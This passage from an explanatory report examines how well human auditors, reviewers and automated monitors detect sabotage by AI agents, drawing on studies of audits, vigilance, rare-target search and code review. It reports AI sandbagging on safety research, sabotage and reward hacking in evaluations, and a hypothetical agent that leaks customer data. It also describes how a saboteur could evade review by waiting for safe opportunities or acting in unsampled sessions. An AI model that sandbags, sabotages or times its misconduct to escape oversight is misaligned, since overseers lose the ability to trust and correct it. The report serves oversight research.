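The saboteur had to attack every project, including those with no subtle way to do it. A real saboteur could do honest work most of the time and attack only when the chances looked good. To get some idea of how much this matters, Shenoy and colleagues had the saboteur rate, before seeing any audits, how easy each finished attack would be to find. They then recalculated the results using only the attacks it had rated hardest to find.

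The three remaining records contained only two distinct attacks, because two of the records were nearly identical. No human and none of the nine models identified any of the planted faults in them, even partially. On a score that weights major faults three times as heavily as minor ones, humans fell from 24.7% to zero and the average AI auditor from 27.0% to zero.

General suspicion did not fall for these two attacks. The human AUROC on them was 0.75, compared with 0.59 overall, although two attacks are far too few to show that auditors did better. If the pattern is real, the auditors sensed that something was wrong but couldn't say what. A company could still act on that suspicion by asking another team to repeat the project, but it would not know what to repair or which other projects might have the same fault.

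The saboteur's ratings predicted what auditors found only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.53 for human audits. The saboteur also gave the ratings after building each attack, so they don't show that someone could pick out the safest opportunities in advance. Still, average detection rates across all 12 records probably overstate how well these auditors would do against an opponent who waits for a safe opportunity.

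### What a flag means when sabotage is rare

Even the average results would be hard to use in practice. Suppose a company audits 10,000 projects, 1% of which contain sabotage, and flags a project whenever an auditor puts the chance of sabotage at 54% or more. At that threshold, recall in the study was 51% and the false positive rate was 31%. At those rates, the company would flag about 51 of the 100 sabotaged projects and about 3,070 of the 9,900 projects without sabotage.

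- Sabotaged projects: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100
- Honest projects: 10,000 − 100 = 9,900
- Sabotaged projects flagged: 100 × 0.51 = 51
- Honest projects flagged: 9,900 × 0.31 = 3,069
- All flags: 51 + 3,069 = 3,120
- Precision: 51 / 3,120 = 0.016, or about 1.6%

The company misses 49 of the 100 sabotaged projects, and for each one it flags, it also flags about 60 honest projects. An auditor's flag therefore raises the chance that a project contains sabotage only from 1%, the rate across all projects, to 1.6%.

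For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the company could flag only 51 of the 9,900 honest projects. That is a false positive rate of about 0.5%, roughly one sixtieth of the auditors' rate.

Changing the threshold doesn't come close to this. At a threshold of 30%, the auditors flagged sabotage in 82% of audits of sabotaged projects, but also in 73% of audits of honest ones. At 70%, the figures were 22% and 20%, so even a fairly confident accusation carried almost no information. No audit of an honest project reached a suspicion of 90%, but only two audits of sabotaged projects did. The lack of false flags at that level doesn't prove much either, because if the true false positive rate were 3% and the audits were independent, 49 audits of honest projects would still have a 22% chance of producing none.

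Auditors would probably behave differently if sabotage were rare, which the calculation doesn't account for. An auditor who knows that only one project in 100 is sabotaged should be slower to accuse, which would reduce false alarms but also miss more sabotage. That caution would not by itself make sabotaged projects easier to tell from honest ones, and auditors who expect to find nothing may also look less carefully.

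Nobody knows how often AI agents commit sabotage in real use. Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) put Gemini models in 17 simulated settings that gave them reasons to commit sabotage, and they misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. UK AISI has tested models as research agents in 297 scenarios set inside AI companies, with AI graders and human reviewers looking for sabotage. Shenoy and colleagues cite similar tests by Kirk and colleagues (2026), in which models never started sabotage unprompted, but some continued it when researchers gave them a record in which it had already begun. If the true rate is closer to one project in 1,000, only about one sabotage flag in 600 would be correct.

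### Why honest mistakes look like sabotage

There are so many false alarms because honest research also contains bugs, dead ends and doubtful choices of method. Shenoy and colleagues deliberately left such flaws in the honest projects because a reviewer of real work would find them too. Reviewers can see from a record that the researcher chose a weak method, but they can seldom tell whether the researcher knew it was weak.

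An auditor who finds a fault may still be unable to tell whether it was deliberate. One project wrongly reported that an attack on AI training had failed. An auditor correctly identified the major fault, which was that the project had not used a better method that the rules allowed. The same auditor still put the chance of sabotage below 50%, as did the two others who examined the project. This judgement was defensible, because an honest researcher could also have overlooked the method, and the auditor had no good evidence about why it was not used.

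A surprising result is only a weak reason to suspect sabotage, because honest results often surprise experts too. When researchers tried to predict the honest results of six projects, they were fully right on only 39.8% of the points at stake and wrong on 32.6%.

The same problem arises outside research. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for real incidents of AI systems pursuing hidden aims, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files without being asked. The agent might be pursuing a different goal from the user's, or it might have misunderstood or forgotten the instructions. The study tells its classifier to assume an ordinary error when it is unsure. That is fair when the results will be used to make public accusations, but the classifier will miss any sabotage that looks like a mistake. Assuming sabotage instead would mislabel ordinary errors, and neither rule helps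 a reviewer learn the agent's intent.

Some misbehavior falls between an accident and a hidden plan. *Gram* attributes many of the Gemini models' misdeeds to "overeagerness", meaning that they committed too fully to a role or goal. These actions were deliberate in that the models chose them, but they may not have been part of any lasting plan against the user. A reviewer who must choose between "sabotage" and "mistake" cannot classify such a case accurately.

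While labelling transcripts of agents at work, METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, found that one agent had given up on a machine-learning task after using only 50.2% of its available tokens, though people and other models had completed the task. The agent might have been sandbagging, or it might have run out of ideas. METR warns that models can show such behaviour for entirely benign reasons.

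Comparing many sessions can reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single record. Shenoy and colleagues report that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks and presented some of them as safety research. The model completed fewer of those, and much of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals and sessions in which the model said it intended to hold back. A reviewer who read any one of the remaining sessions might have seen only an agent failing at a hard task. The comparison shows that the stated purpose of the work affected the model's results. This is much better evidence of sabotage than a single failure, but it doesn't establish what the model was aware of.

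Reviewers need to know whether a serious mistake was deliberate because a company that finds sabotage has to doubt everything else the same agent has done, rather than just fix the mistake and move on. If they only wanted to correct the project, they could ignore intent, since a major fault ruins the conclusion either way. But if the company treated every serious mistake as sabotage, it would soon doubt all its research, and the doubt would be useless.

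### How far the result carries

One person carried out all the sabotage, so that person's habits and skills shaped every attack. Another saboteur might be better or worse, and an AI might go about it differently. The organisers also chose ten questions they found relevant and feasible, rather than a sample of AI research in general. Shenoy and colleagues therefore present the study as a calibration point. It shows that this kind of sabotage can get past this kind of audit, but not how often other attempts would.

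The saboteur also benefited from having already completed each project honestly, and so knew which conclusion to change and what a plausible project looked like. The researcher had written down some sabotage plans before doing the honest work, but seven of ten sabotaged records contained major faults that weren't in those plans, and three used none of the planned ideas. An AI facing a new question would usually lack this knowledge, although it could change its plan as results came in, or do poor work in a way that didn't depend on the answer.

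More experienced auditors might have done better, but the study offers little evidence either way. Among the fifteen auditors who described their backgrounds and had scores for major faults, neither machine learning nor AI safety experience was clearly related to those scores, though some experience categories contained only one or two people. Auditors also didn't clearly improve with practice, even though they learned the truth after every audit, but few did many audits and none earned a bonus for being right. A professional team that spent months on such cases could be considerably better.

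The missing chain of thought may matter more. The saboteur in this study was a person whose reasoning was not recorded, whereas a company reviewing its own AI agents may have pages of reasoning for every session. METR tested automated monitors on software and research tasks and found that access to reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately holds back. Access made little difference for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by breaking or sidestepping the rules of the task. METR suspects this is because a reward hack has to appear in the code or other output, but sandbagging can leave no sign there.

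With access to the models' reasoning, the best of these monitors caught 80–90% of the bad runs at a false positive rate of 5%. That is far better than the human auditors did in the sabotage study, but the cases were easier. METR had found no natural examples of deliberate sabotage, so it told models to underperform, and their reasoning often stated the plan plainly. Even at these rates, if 1% of all runs were bad, only about 15% of the flagged runs would be bad.

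Reviewers may not be able to rely on such open reasoning for long. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Their findings come from AISI's tests of leading models before release. The sabotage study may therefore be too pessimistic about companies that can read their agents' reasoning today, but more accurate about future agents whose reasoning reveals less.

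Ordinary agent work also differs from research. Nobody knows the answer to a new research question in advance, and a poor choice of method can be enough to spoil the research. The developer in the payment example at least knows what the software is supposed to do and can run it. Testing the product does seem to help. In *ResearchArena* (2026), which Shenoy and colleagues cite, Libon and colleagues found that monitors detected more sabotage when they could run and probe what an agent had produced, though they still missed some attacks. Rule-breaking of the kind METR calls reward hacking should be even easier to detect, because a reader can compare the action with the rule. But some software work is more like research. For instance, an agent asked to assess a system's security could do a weak assessment that contains no false statement. And a reviewer who has only the finished code has even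 less evidence than these auditors had.

People can recognise some sabotage. Anthropic reports that a person working with an automated auditing agent correctly identified three models that committed overt sabotage and cleared two benign ones. Five models is a small sample, and the person was auditing models before release, not reading the records of finished projects. The main difference from the test that Shenoy's auditors failed is probably that this sabotage was overt. Together, the two results suggest that a company should be much more confident in its reviewers' ability to spot blatant misconduct than in their ability to clear an agent of subtle misconduct.

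Some of the study's other conditions favoured the auditors. Half of the projects were sabotaged, the saboteur could not decline to attack, and the auditors knew that nobody had tampered with the logs. A more realistic test might produce a better result if the auditors were experienced, had access to full reasoning and faced a less well-informed saboteur, but it could easily produce a worse one if sabotage were rare and the saboteur waited for the best opportunity.

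### An experiment that would settle more

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes testing the whole review process under working conditions. A company would plant known flaws among its agents' real activity and count how many got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo has already done this with monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no comparable public test of human reviewers. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

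Other fields already do something similar. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays to measure how often the screeners notice them. American clinical laboratories have to test, alongside real patients' samples, some samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people who suspect a test behave differently, so detection rates in tests would probably be higher than in real reviews.

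A test that could answer the questions Shenoy's study leaves open would need several saboteurs, including AI models, who had not seen the honest results and could choose when to attack. The reviewers should be the people who normally do the work, and they should not know how many cases are bad. They should also have to choose which diagnoses to act on and then repair the faults.

The test would have to be large. About 100 planted cases would be enough to estimate recall to within roughly ten percentage points. Reviewers would also have to examine about 600 honest projects without flagging any to show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below the 0.5% needed in the earlier example. At 90 minutes each, the honest projects alone would take 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time work for one person. This is expensive for an academic study but not for a company that relies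 on human review to protect its most important research. The company could also show the agents' chain of thought to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers, to find out how much its absence contributed to the poor results in Shenoy's study.

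## How reading volume, fatigue and rare targets limit reviewers

Shenoy's auditors had 90 minutes for each piece of work. Few reviewers will get that long, and a long agent session can take far longer to read. A transcript of 2 million tokens, well below the 13 million that Choi's 25-hour coding run used, would contain roughly 1.5 million words, at about three-quarters of a word per token. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take 100 hours. In four hours without a break, the developer in the payment example would read 60,000 words, or 4% of the transcript.

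Word count is only a rough guide to reading time. A reviewer can skip repeated file contents and routine test output, but code and error messages take longer to understand than ordinary prose. Even small tasks leave a lot to read. Passi and Singh describe a team of five agents that had to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to produce the answer, which was two city names, and their log ran to 7,230 words, or about 29 minutes of reading.

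Reviewers can miss a faulty method if they give in to the temptation to skip the log and check only the answer. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its final figures fell within the accepted range. The team had to go through its steps to find that it had used one fly's data to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

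### What a random sample can find

A company that can't read every session can read a random sample. If a share *p* of all sessions is bad, the chance that a sample of *n* sessions contains no bad ones is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table gives the results for a base rate of 0.1%. The last column assumes that reviewers recognise only half of the bad sessions they read, which is about how often Shenoy's auditors flagged sabotaged projects at a threshold of 54%.

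| Sessions read | Chance that the sample contains a bad one | Chance that reviewers recognise one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 39.4% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% | 77.7% |

A random sample can turn up one bad session and still miss most of the others. If a company runs 100,000 sessions and 100 are bad, a sample of 1,000 will contain one of the 100 on average. At the 50 sessions a week that Anthropic's researchers read, reviewers picking at random would need 14 weeks to have an even chance of opening a bad one.

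Random samples are more useful for estimating how common bad sessions could be. If reviewers read 1,000 random sessions and find no bad ones, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of its sessions are bad, provided the reviewers would recognise every bad session they read. If they would recognise only half, the limit rises to 0.6%, or 600 bad sessions in 100,000.

### Attention during a long watch

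These figures hold only if a reviewer reads the last session as attentively as the first. Psychologists have doubted this since the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers missed more and more German submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps but occasionally jumped two steps at once. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*, the hand made about 12 double jumps every half-hour, and shifts usually lasted two hours.

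*Vigilance and Target Detection*, from the US National Academies, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then more slowly. Many later experiments showed the same pattern. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes.

Researchers still disagree about why observers miss more signals the longer they watch. Tired observers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, they may still notice it but want stronger evidence before they report it, or they may have stopped looking. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, cites a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions, most of which showed some loss of ability to tell signals apart. Critics replied in 2016 that people in many such experiments raise almost no false alarms, even at the start. If they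 become more cautious, their false alarms can hardly fall any further but their correct detections can, so the usual calculation shows a loss of ability when only their caution has changed. According to the review, this does happen but doesn't explain every case.

How a company should respond to missed problems depends on why reviewers miss them. A reviewer who has become too cautious about flagging problems may have noticed an odd command and decided it wasn't worth raising, so the company could recover it by asking for a list of doubtful cases. That wouldn't work if the reviewer's mind had wandered, because they wouldn't have noticed the command.

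It is uncertain how much of this applies to reading transcripts. Mackworth's double jumps lasted only a moment, whereas a reader can go back to a line in a transcript. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when signals persist. Task complexity also matters, but its effect is inconsistent. The National Academies describe experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in performance, although they missed signals throughout. In another experiment, the performance of people watching three displays began to decline from the first signal.

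Reviewers probably read less carefully late in the day, but that is an inference, and a clock experiment can't establish a safe shift length for transcript review.

### Missing what is rarely there

Searching for rare targets is closer to what transcript reviewers do. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe's team suggested that people who keep correctly answering "nothing here" gradually give up each search sooner.

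Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), offered a less worrying explanation for why people miss rare targets. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among pictures of toys, food, clothes and birds. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Images containing a tool | Tools missed without corrections | Tools missed with corrections |
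|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but had already pressed the wrong key out of habit. When people could correct their answers, the remaining rise from 4% to 10% was not statistically significant, but each group had only ten people, so the experiment could have missed a real effect.

Later research suggests that this explanation works mainly for easy searches. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) notes that in harder searches, people kept missing rare targets even when they could correct their answers or had to confirm them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained radiologists and US airport screeners also miss targets more often when those targets are rare, but Fleck and Mitroff cite a large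 study of radiologists that found no significant effect.

There is also newer evidence that people's minds wander when they rarely find anything. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches in which either 10% or 50% of the displays contained a target. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering.

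Bad agent sessions may be much rarer than the targets in most of these experiments. At a base rate of 0.1%, someone reading 50 random sessions a week would read about one bad session every 20 weeks. The nearest comparison is a study of a screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The study itself, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that the detection rate rose with the logarithm of how often an item appeared.

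Other illegal items turned up much more often, so the players still had plenty to find, but they seem to have paid less attention to the kinds they rarely saw. If reviewers do the same, someone who finds a disabled test every week may become good at spotting disabled tests and still overlook an agent that sends a password to an outside server.

Some of this is likely to occur in transcript review too. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screener's image, unlike the brief signals in attention experiments, stays visible until the screener moves on. A transcript does too, and people also overlook plainly visible things in text. *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) treats missing a typo in a paper as the same kind of error as failing to see a cyclist at a junction.

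The habitual key press probably doesn't carry over to transcript review, because nobody decides about an hour's reading by reflex, but giving up early and losing focus could. A baggage screener knows what a gun looks like, whereas a transcript reviewer often has to understand the task before an action looks wrong. The miss rates from these experiments are therefore poor estimates for transcripts, and the true rates could well be higher.

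When real targets become scarce, people can also start to count more things as targets, which Cox (2026) contrasts with the tendency to miss rare targets in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. A reviewer who hasn't seen serious misconduct for months might start to report agents that are merely clumsy. That would use up investigators' time without making the reviewer better at finding serious cases.

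### Relying on the machine's verdict

Reviewers often see a monitor's score or an AI-written summary before they start reading. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on how people use such advice. It distinguishes complacency, in which people with other work to do stop checking an automated system properly, from automation bias, in which imperfect advice leads people into mistakes. Someone may miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, or act on a false warning.

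Experts were prone to both complacency and automation bias. Simple practice didn't overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. Reminding reviewers to think for themselves is therefore unlikely to keep them from relying too much on AI summaries.

Parasuraman and Manzey wrote about automated systems such as those in aircraft, long before AI agents, so applying their conclusions to transcripts is again an inference. The inference is fairly safe, because a reviewer with a long queue and a monitor's verdict on every session is in much the same situation they describe. If the monitor has highlighted three passages in a 1.5-million-word transcript, the reviewer will read those three and probably little else.

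People can also trust a machine too little, as the Anthropic reviewers who dismissed correct flags did. This could become a habit when most flags are false.

### Which remedies work

Asking people to concentrate doesn't seem to help. Mackworth urged participants to be especially attentive, but it made no difference. Becker and colleagues list other methods that failed with rare targets, including making people wait before they answer and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at yet.

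There is better evidence for planted test cases. Companies can use them to measure reviewers, as Pistillo and colleagues propose, and the cases may also improve reviewers' performance. Becker's team had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the displays. In one condition, the researchers added 50 displays with a planted T and pointed it out after each answer. In another, they added a block of 50 displays, half of which contained a T. Both additions helped the students find more of the real Ts without significantly increasing false alarms.

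The benefit of planting targets didn't extend to other kinds of target. In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a third experiment, planted targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%, but eye tracking showed that people examined no more items than before. They looked first at items that resembled the letter planted most often, which may explain why the benefit was limited to that letter.

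A company can plant only problems it already knows about, such as disabled tests and leaked passwords. Its reviewers may get better at finding those without getting better at finding a trick that nobody at the company has thought of. To limit this, the company could keep changing what it plants and draw on incidents at other companies, although that still covers only known methods.

Planting enough cases to change what reviewers expect also takes up their time. Raising the apparent base rate from 0.1% to 10% would mean planting about one in ten of the sessions they read, or five of the 50 a week. Reviewers could spare that time, but in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, participants who couldn't correct their answers still missed 19% of the tools at a base rate of 10%.

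A company might get more from spending that time on a second reader. Chen and Howe compared the two approaches by having volunteers, not radiologists, check simulated scans. In one, two people independently checked each image and a third settled any disagreement, as an Australian breast-screening service does. In the other, one person checked each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add images with planted targets, so that 44% of the images contained a target. The planted targets probably led people to find more of the real ones and to raise more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that people became better at telling targets from harmless images. They had hoped to propose a clinical trial but decided against it.

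How much a second reader helps depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. If each misses 30% of bad sessions and their misses are independent, only 9% of bad sessions will get past both. Experimental results differ on how close people come to this. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which working in pairs reduced the extra misses that occur when targets are rare, and one in which it didn't.

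How much a second reader helps may depend partly on how well hidden the target is. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) reports that when people saw the same displays twice, most misses were random, so a second look had a good chance of succeeding. But *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports that when some targets were camouflaged, people missed the same target twice in 12.8% of cases, compared with 6.8% expected by chance. These experiments tested one person looking twice, and two people might differ more. Still, competent sabotage is deliberately camouflaged, and no human auditor in Shenoy's study identified any part of 16 of the 33 planted faults. A second reader is therefore more useful against random misses than against deception. Each reader should also reach a conclusion before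 seeing the other's, because working in a team does not prevent automation bias and could easily spread one reader's mistake to the other.

Short shifts are easy to arrange, and they worked well in experiments on fading attention. In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call or a half-hour break reduced or removed the decline, as did telling people how they were doing. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced it. An interruption sets a transcript reader back more than someone watching a clock, because the reader needs time to recall what the agent was doing. Breaks between sessions, or between distinct stages of a long one, would avoid most of that delay. Attention may not decline in the same way with transcripts, so short shifts are a sensible but unproven precaution.

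Companies could also require reviewers to write down a judgement on every session. The closest evidence from research on rare targets comes from experiments that changed the question people answered. Becker and colleagues describe one in which people had to pick the item that looked most like the target, instead of saying whether a target was there. The extra misses that occur when targets are rare disappeared, but every image without a target produced a false candidate. When other researchers added a second step that asked people whether the item they had picked was a target, the extra misses came back.

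A company could require reviewers to name the most suspicious action in each session and explain it, even when they pass the session as harmless. This might not make their verdicts more accurate, but it would record what they noticed and dismissed. A colleague could then compare the notes across sessions and might find the same odd action in several. Reviewers should also be able to reopen a decision, since some of Fleck and Mitroff's participants realised their mistake only after answering.

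Choosing sessions by risk can help reviewers find more bad ones without paying closer attention. Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 sessions are bad, and 60 of those are among the 5,000 sessions in which an agent could use passwords or change live systems. In this group, 1.2% of sessions are bad, compared with 0.1% overall. If reviewers read 50 sessions from the group each week, their chance of opening at least one bad session in a given week is 1 − 0.988^50, or about 45%, compared with 4.9% for a random sample of the same size. They would also see a bad session about every two weeks instead of every 20, which might help them stay alert.

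This gain depends entirely on knowing where the risk is. The other 95,000 sessions still contain 40 bad ones, and an agent that wanted to avoid review would have good reason to misbehave there. The company could spend ten of its 50 weekly readings on random sessions from this group, but that would lower its overall chance of opening a bad session in a given week from 45% to about 39%. After a year, the random readings would have only about a one in five chance of including any of the 40.

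## What a reviewer can learn from the changed code alone

A developer who can't read a million words of transcript can still read the code the agent delivered. In the payment example, that means reading 2,000 changed lines instead of a transcript that would take days. The firm will run those lines, while much of the transcript covers drafts and test output that nobody needs any more. Developers are also used to this kind of review because they have long reviewed each other's changes this way.

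Diff review is therefore cheap to adopt. What it can catch depends first on whether the harm left any trace in the files.

### A sound fix from a bad session

Suppose one of the payment firm's tests fails after the move to the new library. The test asks for the total of a refund with no items in it. Python's `sum` function returns the whole number 0 in that case, but the new library accepts only decimal amounts. The agent makes this change:

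```diff
 def refund_total(items):
-    return sum(item.amount for item in items)
+    return sum((item.amount for item in items), Decimal("0"))
```

The new line starts the sum from a decimal zero, so an empty refund also produces a decimal. It is the right fix, and a competent reviewer would approve it within a minute. Now suppose the transcript also contains these events:

- The agent copied 300 real customer records from the live database to a test server to reproduce the error.
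- It pasted the full error message, which included a customer's name and address, into a public debugging website.
- It first tried changing a currency setting on a server that other teams share. This didn't help, and the agent moved on without changing the setting back.
- It reran the one failing test but not the other 411.

None of these events changed the firm's code, so the diff doesn't show them. The skipped tests matter least, because the firm can run all 412 tests itself before accepting the change. The other three events have already had their effects, so rejecting the code would not, for instance, remove the customer's address from the website. The reviewer also has no reason to reject the code.

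A diff also leaves out the mistakes an agent fixed along the way. *Between the Commits* (2026) points out that earlier measurements of errors in AI-generated code could not include errors that the agent caught and fixed before committing its work. A reviewer would want to look harder at a clean diff if the agent had failed repeatedly before producing it, but the diff alone doesn't show whether that happened.

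*Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi et al., 2026) compares eleven things reviewers want to know about a change with what a session record contains. The record directly provides only one of them, which is the agent, model and instructions that produced the code. It provides part of the information for most of the others. For example, it can show which checks the agent ran after its last edit, whether they were the project's own tests or scripts the agent had written, and whether the agent altered a check between runs. The reviewer still has to judge whether a passing test exercised the change at all.

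### Reading speed and the size of a change

In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. Developers who read no more than 200 lines an hour found more than half of the defects in the code. Reading speed still mattered after Kemerer and Paulk accounted for differences in the developers' ability.

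Reviewers who read faster find far fewer defects. At one organisation in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020), developers who checked their own code at over 700 lines an hour found 14% of the defects, while colleagues who inspected it at a little over 200 found 68%. The colleagues were also new to the code, so speed wasn't the only difference. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites measurements from 1991 in which inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines at 150 lines an hour, but only 0.8% at 750. At those rates, a reviewer of the payment change would find 74 errors in about 13 hours or 16 in under three. This gap may be partly because people read simple code faster and simple code contains fewer errors.

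The best-known practical limits on code review come from a study of 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, an article by the company that made the review software, recommends reading no more than 200 to 400 lines at once, no faster than 500 lines an hour, and for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes. The payment change would need at least five sittings under these limits. It would take ten hours at Kemerer and Paulk's rate of 200 lines an hour, which is more than the one morning the developer has.

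Reviewers can miss a flaw even in a short diff. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review a change of about 140 lines containing a security flaw. One version had a textbook SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. The other accepted negative numbers where it should not have. Participants could have found either flaw from the changed code alone, though the SQL injection was much easier to spot. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again, but 60 of the 146 never found it.

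The participants had little at stake, so professionals reviewing their own product's code may do better. But the participants had advantages that most reviewers of agents' code lack, including a small change and an explicit warning. The result is a reason to doubt that a quick reading of 2,000 lines would reveal a security flaw.

### How people review agents' pull requests

Many recent studies use AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 of these pull requests in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* and found that 61% had no recorded review. AI tools did much of the reviewing, and a person took part in reviewing only about 16% of all the requests.

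However, people seem to review agents' work about as often as they review each other's. In projects with both kinds of pull request, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of those by agents and 31% of those by humans. Their comments differed more. About 26% of people's comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on requests by humans. Not all the other comments were careful reviews, since Duma and colleagues also counted remarks such as "thanks".

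Whether accepted code gets reviewed also varies with who submits it. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) found in *On Autopilot?* that 79% of accepted pull requests that developers had written with an AI agent received no comment or review from anyone else on the project, compared with 20% of those written without AI. When an agent submitted the request from its own account, fewer than 2% of the accepted ones went without a human response. Developers who submit AI-written code under their own names may already have checked it, or their colleagues may assume they have. Gao and colleagues also suspect that many of these requests were for easy tasks.

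Relying on any one of these percentages would be a mistake. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies using AIDev reach opposite conclusions about the size of agents' changes, how often projects accept them and how much effort reviewers spend, depending on which agents and projects they include. The AIDev data are also getting old. Amplifying's mid-2026 figure for accepted requests that had no human reviewer comes from a small sample, but it is a better guide to current practice in established projects.

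Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who reviewed agents' code repeatedly during 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't just become more lenient overall.

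Yu and colleagues think reviewers probably got used to approving agents' code and stopped reading it closely, and they cite the drop in comments as evidence. But a careful reviewer who finds fewer faults will also write fewer comments. The agents received updates during the year, and the study had no measure of the code's quality. Someone would have to check the approved code for missed defects to tell these explanations apart.

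People say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving it. If doubts remained, 44% would block an AI-written request, but only 19% a human-written one. Behaviour doesn't match these intentions very well. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners looked at the falsely labelled code for longer, but their eye movements showed no sign of more thorough inspection.

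Only a quarter of the 116 people surveyed for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 99% had at some point accepted code that turned out to contain a subtle bug. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 385 developers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex, but an AI label made no clear difference.

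There is less evidence about security flaws. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) studied agents' pull requests that projects accepted or rejected without any discussion, and 98.5% of them caused no net change in the number of security vulnerabilities in the project. Most silent approvals therefore probably did no harm to security. But a request's effect on security made no difference to whether the project accepted it, so any checks for security flaws had no visible effect on the decisions.

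### When the fault is something missing

Reviewers of a diff look at what the agent changed, so they can easily overlook something it should have changed and didn't. Guo, Gu and colleagues studied 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve real software issues (*Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, 2026). Official tests found 101 of the attempts defective, and in 76 of these the agent had left out something the task required.

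In one case, a feature of the web framework Django was supposed to reject any value other than true or false. The agent added a check for values `not in (True, False)`, in the right place and with a test. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the check lets 1 through. Every line of the diff looks reasonable, and a reviewer has to think of the number 1 to find the fault.

On a smaller set of these attempts, Guo and colleagues showed AI reviewers only the diff. One small model accepted all nine changes with omissions, and GPT-4.1, a stronger model, caught 27% of the defects. None of the six models achieved its best balance between catching defects and accepting good changes when given the raw session record. The researchers deliberately chose reviewers weaker than the agent, and today's best models would probably do better.

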